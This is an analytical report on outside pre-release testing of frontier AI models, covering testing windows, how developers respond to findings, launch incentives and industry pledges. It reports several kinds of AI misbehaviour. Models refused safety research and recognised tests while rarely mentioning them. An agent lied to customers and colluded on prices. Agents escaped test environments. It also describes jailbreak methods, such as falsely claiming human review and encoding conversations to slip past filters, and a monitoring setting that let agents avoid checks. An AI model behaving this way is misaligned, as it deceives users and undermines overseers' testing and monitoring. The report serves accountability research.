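AISI found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research 26% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Less reassuringly, it was better than the older models at recognising tests and less likely to mention them. When AISI asked it to pick out the evaluation from two conversations, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. It mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the older models.

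That weakens the finding about sabotage, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. AISI acknowledged this in its statement in Anthropic's system card. It added that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident of not being caught, and that AISI had tested a limited number of scenarios and no other kinds of risk. AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model, so testing an early snapshot was less of a problem than having little time to test.

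Apollo Research received one checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26. In preliminary tests it saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it was being evaluated. This seems to conflict with AISI's 2.3%, though the two groups used different tests and may have had different checkpoints. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments, and that developing them would take significant time. It gave no formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote, Apollo asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

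Anthropic launched the model 12 days after Apollo first got access, and miclchen reports that Apollo's actual testing window was even shorter. The model also recognised Apollo's tests, so the schedule was not the only problem. Nobody knows whether 20 business days would have been enough to solve this, but Anthropic released the model without giving Apollo that time to try.

CAISI also had access to the model for one week. Andon Labs had it run a simulated vending-machine business, mainly to measure its capabilities, and noticed that it colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6. In that report, Anthropic cited external testing as part of its evidence that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own. That testing deserves little weight as evidence, given the limits AISI and Apollo described.

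Under the lenient reading, Opus 4.6 counts as tested because of AISI's work alone. The strict reading requires a test of what the model can do in a dangerous field, and AISI mostly measured what the model was inclined to do, so the verdict under that reading depends on CAISI's week with the model.

### Signs in a system card that a test was shallow

Missing details are common, so one gap proves little. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the one on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. These figures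 describe how well companies reported their tests, and a good test can have a poor write-up. Several of the following signs together are more worrying:

- The card names a tester but gives no dates or number of working days. SecureBio discloses its access window in its own reports, so it's worth checking whether the tester has published one.
- The tester had an early checkpoint, and neither side says how it compares with the released model.
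- The tested version still had its filters or learned refusals, and the developer presents low scores as evidence of low ability.
- The card reports "no evidence" of a danger without saying how many attempts the tester made, or with which tools.
- All the outside work was on jailbreaks, or in a field other than the one where the developer's own results were most alarming.
- The only account of the findings is the developer's paraphrase.

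The Opus 4.6 card has few of these signs, even though the outside tests it describes were limited. Anthropic disclosed that AISI had three working days, and it published AISI's list of limitations and Apollo's reasons for giving no assessment. A less candid developer could have truthfully written that AISI and Apollo Research had tested the model before release and found no sabotage or egregious misalignment.

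## What happens after outside testers report a risk

The public loses more from a model going untested if the developer would have acted on the findings. In one of the few clear cases on the public record, SecureBio reported a gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, and OpenAI then supplied a better variant before launch.

### How often developers respond in public

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, looked for such responses. Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center published the paper on November 18, 2026. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

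The researchers then kept only adverse findings that rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Using those standards makes it harder for a company to dismiss the findings as concerns it doesn't share. Of the 211 remaining findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

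For each of these, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company itself had to document the response publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

| Step | Findings | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% |
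| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% |
| Findings with a specific, proportionate and attributed company response | 25 | 14% |

The other 154 significant findings, or 86%, had no such response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Developers may have responded to some of the other 86% of risks, because a company that fixes a flaw without crediting the tester, or describes its fix too vaguely, counts as not having responded. Companies have a decent reason to say little, since a detailed account of a patched weakness can help attackers find similar ones. If developers publicly credited outsiders for half of their fixes, they responded to about 28% of the significant findings (0.14 / 0.5). If they credited outsiders for one fix in five, they responded to about 70%.

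Nobody knows what share of reported risks developers fix, but it is probably well below 100%. When OpenAI described AISI's work on its biology safeguards in 2025, it mentioned more than a dozen vulnerability reports but explained only some of the resulting fixes. The reported risks probably also include some in open-weight models, which developers can't fix after release.

The 86% figure excludes findings that stayed private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses exit clauses, which let a developer keep adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. A private finding may have led to a fix before launch or to nothing, so including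 these cases could raise or lower the figure.

The study is more useful as evidence about accountability than about what outside tests achieve. For about six in seven significant findings, outsiders have no specific company statement to check. The 14% doesn't measure the tests' effect, because a company's own staff might have found some of the same flaws.

### Fixes that outsiders prompted

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the British and American institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer and visits websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI, the American institute, found two new security flaws in it that July. At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacks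 the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. CAISI had used early access to learn how the system was built, but it attacked the released version, so the flaws had already reached customers.

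AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards began earlier in the process. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes and OpenAI strengthened them in response. The two met about once a week. AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Its reports led OpenAI to fix its products, change how it enforced its policies and train its classifiers further. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than at the start.

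*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar case, in which CAISI and AISI tested Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the exchange, a weakness Anthropic then patched. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the filters missed them. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of blocking that one method.

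Companies choose which success stories to tell, and neither post mentions a finding that the company declined to act on. Still, the accounts are specific enough that the institutes could dispute them if they were wrong, and the AI Security Institute welcomed both posts on its website.

All these fixes are to defences, which are easier to change quickly than a model's abilities. Neither company says it postponed a launch because of what the institutes found.

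### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic took a model off the market after outside researchers found a flaw, but only because the US government intervened. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. On June 12, the government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

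According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company responded by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The controls may be the single binding action that Casper and colleagues counted.

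Anthropic never accepted that the finding was serious. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that the research wasn't geared towards offensive purposes.

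Others described a much larger problem. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government stepped in. AISI also had a jailbreak, and with two more days of testing it got the model to carry out several malicious steps in some cases, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, though it was unclear whether this influenced the order.

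Anthropic gives the more detailed account of Amazon's technique. It says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. AISI's result is a reason for some doubt, because it suggests Amazon's technique wasn't the only way past the safeguards.

The case also shows the limits of testing before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. They found no universal jailbreak, but within three days of the launch a narrower bypass had become a national security matter.

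Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, so it isn't an obvious whistleblower, and under the strict reading it wouldn't count as an independent tester. Its chief executive nevertheless called the treasury secretary about the problem, according to a Wall Street Journal report that SiliconANGLE cites. Investors have a financial reason to play down risks, so Amazon's stake is a poor reason to discount its warning, though it would be a good reason for caution if Amazon had offered reassurance.

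### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI appears to have released GPT-5.6 despite a serious finding by outside testers. *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* (Callahan, 2026) reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks that let the model develop exploits autonomously, and that OpenAI released it anyway. This is a secondhand account from a little-known news site, so it deserves less weight than a report by AISI itself.

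OpenAI argues in *GPT-5.6* that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. The company says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. It also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This approach is reasonable for a closed model because the developer can keep protecting it after launch. If OpenAI had blocked AISI's methods by the general release, the finding led to a fix even though it didn't stop the launch.

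The limited preview of GPT-5.6 delayed its general release because the US government wanted to assess the model, not because of a known test result.

GPT-5.6 counts as tested for the Metaculus question, whatever OpenAI did with the findings. The question's title covers only whether an evaluation took place, so the question could resolve No in 2029 even if developers had ignored everything outside testers told them.

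### Do outside tests matter?

OpenAI argues that outside assessments validate safety claims, guard against blind spots and make risks more transparent. The Frontier Model Forum adds that they bring in methods independent of the developer's own. AISI also sees them as a way to give governments a better understanding of what the models can do.

The ChatGPT Agent case supports the point about blind spots. CAISI itself first thought the flaws were unexploitable, and it took people with experience in both conventional security and AI agents to see how to combine them. A critic could answer that one impressive discovery is weak evidence about a typical test. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some received funding from developers whose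 models they helped evaluate.

Critics mostly worry that outside tests lend approval to releases that the testers have no power to stop. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) objects to developers' control over the terms of testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* goes further, saying that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This is close to true for closed models before release, but "entirely" is too strong, because CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 without relying on its developer.

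A company can cite a good test result whenever it likes, while a bad one may stay in a confidential report. For example, when the government questioned the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's statement cited thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the government's own testers, as evidence that the safeguards were strong. The tests did support that claim.

Defenders can reply that testers don't need a veto to matter. Amazon had no authority over the release of Fable 5, but it told people who did. Confidentiality terms can also be negotiated. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let METR publish without their approval, although METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

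Outside tests seem to work well when a developer wants help with its safeguards. There is much less evidence that they restrain a developer determined to launch. The critics therefore make a better case for attaching consequences to findings than for testing less, and they draw that conclusion themselves. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

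### The duty to respond in other industries

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies would respond more consistently if AI had formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, as those industries do.

AI regulation is often compared with drug regulation. Tech Policy Press contrasts AI companies, which decide for themselves whether their systems are safe, with drug companies, which must run clinical trials under rules set by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies also do much of their own testing, so the main difference is that the FDA must approve a new drug before it can be sold in the United States, while no US regulator has to approve a new AI model. Some proposed laws would let the government block one.

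Aviation has a weaker arrangement that would be easier to copy. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but, much like METR, can't order anyone to change anything. However, US law requires the transportation secretary to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board makes to the department, and to give reasons for any refusal. If AI developers had a similar duty, they could still reject findings, but only openly, and the 154 cases without a documented response would be much easier to interpret.

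Some AI executives favour oversight modelled on finance. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and can fine or expel them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Whether that body could punish its members in similar ways matters more than its nominal resemblance to the financial regulator.

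Any duty to respond needs a rule for which findings are serious enough to trigger it. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four factors: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.

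On the first of these, Amazon's technique would score low if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same, and high if it unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5. With a common scale, both sides would have seen what they disagreed about, but someone would still have had to run a test to settle it.

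## Why developers skip or shorten outside tests

Shortly before a launch, a developer has to decide whether a test is worth the delay. It can predict fairly well the sales and ground to rivals it would lose with each day of waiting, but the benefit is uncertain because the test may well find nothing that would have hurt the company.

### The launch decision in numbers

Suppose a developer has a finished model that no outsider has seen. All the figures in this example are invented.

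- A full outside test takes ten working days and a short one takes five. Each day of delay costs $2 million.
- Supporting either test costs another $2 million in staff time and computing.
- The full test has a 6% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cost the company $400 million after launch, and the short test has a 3% chance. The developer can fix whatever the testers find without further delay.
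- Being able to say that outsiders tested the model is worth $5 million.

The full test has an expected benefit of 0.06 × 400 + 5 = $29 million and costs 10 × 2 + 2 = $22 million, so it leaves the company $7 million better off than launching today. The short test leaves it 17 − 12 = $5 million better off.

Now add a rival with a similar model, and suppose that launching after the rival costs the developer a further $30 million in customers.

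| Rival's launch | Full test | Short test | Best choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None expected | +$7 million | +$5 million | Full test |
| In seven working days | −$23 million | +$5 million | Short test |
| Tomorrow | −$23 million | −$25 million | Launch today, untested |
| Already happened, and each day of delay now costs $4 million | −$13 million | −$5 million | Launch today, untested |

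The second row probably describes real launches best. The rival's plans make the full test too expensive, so the developer cuts it short, even though the test is just as good at finding flaws. In the last row, the developer loses the $30 million whatever it does, so its decision depends on how fast customers are leaving. If each day still cost only $2 million, the full test would again be worth the money.

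A developer that trusts its own testers is also more likely to skip outside tests. With no rival, running the full test is better than skipping it if the chance of a costly discovery is above 4.25%. If a rival's release is due in seven working days, the chance must be above 11.75%. A company that thinks its own testers have already found everything serious will put the chance well below either figure.

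Much of the cost disappears if outsiders can test the model while the developer is still finishing it. With no delay, the full test in the example would be worth $27 million. SecureBio seems to have tested GPT-6.2 Astra roughly this way, since OpenAI was still supplying updated versions during the test. However, the testers then see an earlier checkpoint than the one the public gets.

The $400 million is only the company's own loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many AI harms fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little reason to prevent them. If the flaw in the example also cost the public $1 billion, the full test would be the best choice for society in every row of the table.

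### Rivals and the release calendar

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a two-player race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know when it would end.

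The results did not support the main hypothesis. Players whose risk could reach 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those whose risk could reach only 60%. Their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, the opponent's previous move was the most reliable predictor. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models.

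This modestly supports the idea that a rival's launch makes a company cut corners. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis that supports it, and a company has lawyers, boards and safety staff that a player in an experiment lacks. On the other hand, the players bore the whole risk, while an AI company bears only part of it.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one expert predicts that market forces will push firms to release models even when they know internally that serious harm is probable. The expert says this happened in the car and chemical industries.

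Frequent releases make the problem worse. At Anthropic, 84 days passed between the releases of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and 69 days between 5.1 and 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A test of 20 business days takes four weeks, which is roughly a third to two-fifths of each of these gaps. Rival models can also launch very close together, as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did in September 2026, two days apart.

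However, outsiders tested all of these models before release. For the leading companies' best models, competition seems to shorten tests more than it prevents them.

### Secrets

Besides leaks about weak points in their filters, developers have to fear that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Evaluators who work on site learn even more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that they may overhear conversations or see systems outside the scope of their review, and that employees may informally tell them things they haven't told management.

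In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had brought METR in that summer to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

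The need to protect secrets better explains why developers limit outside tests than why they skip them entirely. An evaluator who only sends prompts to a model learns little that a customer couldn't learn a few weeks later. When evaluators need deeper access, developers can restrict them to company-managed devices, log what they do and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that evaluators under strong restrictions could in some respects pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

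### Staff time and written findings

An outside test requires someone at the company to set up access, answer questions, check the draft report and protect whatever the testers see. Charnock and colleagues say that some companies may lack staff with experience of this work or be unable to spare them. The work is probably a small burden compared with a delay, but it falls in the weeks before launch, when the same engineers are busiest. A permanent liaison and standard contracts would help, and a company that has already worked with a tester has less to set up than one arranging its first outside test.

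Lawyers also worry that an outside assessor's written warning about a dangerous model could end up in court if the developer releases the model anyway. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a federal court order that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's forensic report on a data breach. While assessments stay voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them.

It is hard to know how often this decides the matter, since no company would publicly give it as a reason. The argument is also weakened by the fact that a developer's own tests produce documents too. Skipping the outside test removes one possible source of evidence, but the company would have to stop looking for dangers altogether to be sure of having nothing in writing.

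The law can also reward testing. Under a pilot programme in Connecticut, companies that pass an independent assessment can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

### "Only a small step"

Developers often release a model they consider a slight improvement on one that outsiders have already tested. OpenAI reasoned this way about its Pro models. Charnock and colleagues accept a version of this argument, suggesting that basic access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, but this would still mean a lighter test rather than no test. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) likewise describes outside assessments as particularly valuable for models near or past a capability threshold.

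The developer usually decides which updates are too small to need an outside test, but small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose a company arranges an outside test only when a new model completes a dangerous task at least ten percentage points more often than the previous one. Five updates of four points each would raise the rate by 20 points without triggering a test. If the company instead compared each model with the last one that outsiders tested, the third update would trigger a test.

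A model can also change in ways that its capability scores don't show. GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores differed only slightly from GPT-6 Astra's, but without SecureBio's test OpenAI might have launched the model with the gap in its refusals.

### Too few evaluators, and what tests cost

METR had 35 employees in the summer of 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to a Business Insider report relayed by 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find enough qualified people. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, found the same shortage in November and warned that training more people may take longer than many realise.

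Embedded assessments will need the same staff. METR's first one, at Anthropic in March 2026, took one person three weeks. If METR kept two people at each of four companies all year, that would occupy nearly a quarter of the 35. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says evaluators may have to move people away from pre-release tests, though it predicts that demand will eventually bring more people into the field.

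Tests cost more to run as models improve. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running nine models through nine benchmarks once for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, cost about $40,000. That is about $4,400 per model, or $36,000 with the eight repetitions that the article recommends for reliable results. Even the higher figure is less than 0.1% of a $50 million training bill. The price of such tests is therefore a poor reason for a frontier developer to skip them, but it is a real obstacle for a university or a small non-profit.

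Some tests of dangerous capabilities are much more expensive to build. Chris Canal, the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws in software. Canal said that EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. The new test might not stay useful for long. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, tests meant to be challenging for years are "saturated in months".

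The shortage of evaluators may matter less than it seems. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks are all "downstream" of companies choosing whether to let testers in. Testers have to "stay on their good side", so it is harder for them to insist on more time. If Chan is right, doubling the number of evaluators would produce more tests but not necessarily longer ones. The shortage should matter most for developers that don't already work with an evaluator, because METR and its peers will probably serve their existing partners first.

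Some tests by outside partners in 2026 also had effects beyond their intended boundaries. One partner paused its evaluations, and OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it approves tests with internet access or lowered safeguards. OpenAI said it would keep working with outside testers, and the same partners tested GPT-6 Astra, released a month later. The lasting effect is probably more paperwork before the riskiest cyber tests, which could delay them but needn't stop them.

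### Reasons to test anyway

Outsiders sometimes know things that the developer doesn't. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make the company's monitoring system misclassify the activity of internal AI agents and become much less likely to check it. Government testers can offer classified knowledge that no company can get by hiring, and the Frontier Model Forum says outside assessment may be particularly helpful on classified subjects.

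Two incidents have made the possible losses easier to imagine, and might lead a developer to raise the $400 million in the example. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days after the government intervened, longer than many outside tests take. But both incidents are weaker arguments for a test just before launch than they seem. Apollo Research points out that such a test would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident, and Fable 5 was suspended despite extensive testing. A test before launch would still give the company a better answer when officials ask what it knew.

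Officials are asking developers for tests more often. In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had breached several companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The public seems to want more than voluntary tests. Kalkar and colleagues cite a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed down. Politicians read such polls, though answering one commits people to nothing.

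Business customers have an obvious interest in testing. A bank that builds a service on a model, for example, is exposed to the model's weaknesses and can seldom inspect it. There is less evidence that customers act on this interest. OpenAI sold GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro without separate safety cards, and hundreds of thousands of downloads of GLM-5.3 suggest that many users don't wait for outside results.

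Insurers could be stricter. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if governments required frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, insurers would enforce minimum safeguards, and an outside test would be a natural condition of coverage. This is still a proposal, and without a requirement, developers can go uninsured.

Investors mostly push developers to be less cautious. The same article argues that pressure to win the market and to survive makes the owners and managers of AI start-ups less careful about unlikely disasters. An investor can also warn of a problem, as Amazon did with Claude Fable 5, but Amazon is unusual in having its own security researchers to find one.

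### Which pressures are growing, and for whom

OpenAI and Anthropic have had more reason to test since the summer of 2026. Both have had incidents to answer for, and both deal constantly with the US government. OpenAI signed up its four embedded assessors in November when, as Mowshowitz notes, no one was forcing it to. Both companies have also made public promises, so releasing a flagship with no outside test would now attract attention. But they are also under more pressure to hurry, which makes them more likely to shorten a flagship's test than to skip it. It is easier for them to skip tests of their cheaper models and stronger variants, because the small-step argument applies to these and evaluators are scarce.

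Developers that are behind have more reason to hurry, if the race experiment is any guide. xAI fits that pattern, but Meta named eight outside organisations for Muse Spark while still trying to catch up. A large company with a reputation to repair may gain more from outside testers than it loses by waiting for them.

Chinese developers of open-weight models have the weakest incentives to get outside tests before release. Most of the American pressure doesn't reach them. No government can recall downloaded weights, so they have less to lose if a problem is discovered after release. Once the weights are public, CAISI, AISI and various security firms will test the model at their own expense, so the developer has little commercial reason to delay a launch to get the same information. Z.ai did hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds, so these developers aren't indifferent to the danger.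 But the delay lasted 11 days, paying customers could apparently already use the model, and postponing the whole launch would have been a much bigger sacrifice.

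## What developers have promised

A promise to have its models tested gives a developer one more reason to do so when a rival is about to launch. The strength of that reason depends on the promise's wording, which is loose on outside testing. The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic let each company decide when outsiders should test a model. The pledges of autumn 2026 are more specific, but they mostly concern outside checks of a company's controls, and a company could keep them without having each new model tested.

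### The wording of the safety frameworks

Anthropic's framework provides for outside testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". Google and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members arrange outside assessments "where appropriate".

Read literally, these phrases allow companies to skip testing in different cases. "Appropriate" lets a company skip a test it judges not worth doing, while OpenAI's "available and feasible" lets it skip only a test that nobody can do. If a suitable evaluator has staff free and four weeks remain before launch, OpenAI's wording requires a test, however small the update. But OpenAI also sets the launch date, so it can make a test infeasible by leaving too little time for it.

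| Release without an outside test | "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" | "When available and feasible" |
|---|---|---|
| A small update to a tested model | Allowed, if the company thinks the step is too small | Not allowed, if a tester is free and there is time |
| A flagship launched early to match a rival | Hard to justify | Allowed, if the new date leaves no time |
| A cheaper model launched while evaluators are busy with the flagship | Allowed, if the company thinks the risk is low | Allowed |
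| A model with a new ability that no outsider can yet test | Hard to justify | Allowed |

OpenAI seems to read its own phrase more loosely than this. It said it hadn't fully retested some Pro models because they closely resembled tested ones. It didn't say that it couldn't find a tester. So in practice, OpenAI has used the same discretion that Anthropic has under "as appropriate".

There are decent reasons for some flexibility. Under an unconditional promise, a staffing problem at one evaluator could delay a release, and a developer in a hurry could satisfy the promise with a token test. But a company could replace its own discretion with a list of triggers that outsiders can check. UK AISI has suggested testing a model when it passes the previous best on general benchmarks, and testing again after significant changes, such as new tools, fine-tuning for a particular field or a longer context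 window (the amount of text the model can handle at once), or when other people's research makes existing models more capable. Such triggers would make it harder for a developer to skip testing by calling a release "experimental" or minor.

OpenAI endorses outside testing more strongly elsewhere than in its framework. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the role of independent evaluations "critical". The company can sincerely believe this and still rely on the framework's qualifier when a launch is urgent.

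### From the September pledges to the December deadline

By mid-September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments, Anthropic had pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on September 12, according to Mowshowitz. The leaders of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

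The evaluators and their allies responded on September 18 with the open letter on minimum conditions. Besides independence, the AI Evaluator Forum asks each company to embed several organisations with expertise in different risks. It wants evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, to be able to talk to staff one-on-one and to the board directly, and to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies could ask for redactions only within a limited time and only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security. The Forum also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.

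The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Everyone signed in a personal capacity, but others on the list work for METR, SecureBio and similar groups, so the letter is partly an opening position in a negotiation over access, though that doesn't make its conditions unreasonable.

OpenAI published its own terms four days later. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the document, which rests on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case is a structured argument, built from such claims, that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. It must state its assumptions and any remaining risk. OpenAI wants outsiders to examine whether the evidence in its safety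 cases is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in them, and whether its training methods reward deception. It also wants them to test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and prevent models from giving real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

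1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

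Six companies signed. The middle column below shows whether the evaluators' letter cites a public call by the company's leader for embedded evaluators.

| Company | Earlier call cited in the letter | Who signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Dario Amodei |
| OpenAI | Yes | Greg Brockman |
| Google | Yes | Sundar Pichai |
| xAI | Yes | Elon Musk |
| Meta | No | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Nvidia | No | Jensen Huang |
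| Microsoft | Yes | Nobody |
| Amazon | No | Nobody |

Mistral and the Chinese developers didn't sign the accord either, so it doesn't cover the open-weight models most likely to be released without third-party evaluation.

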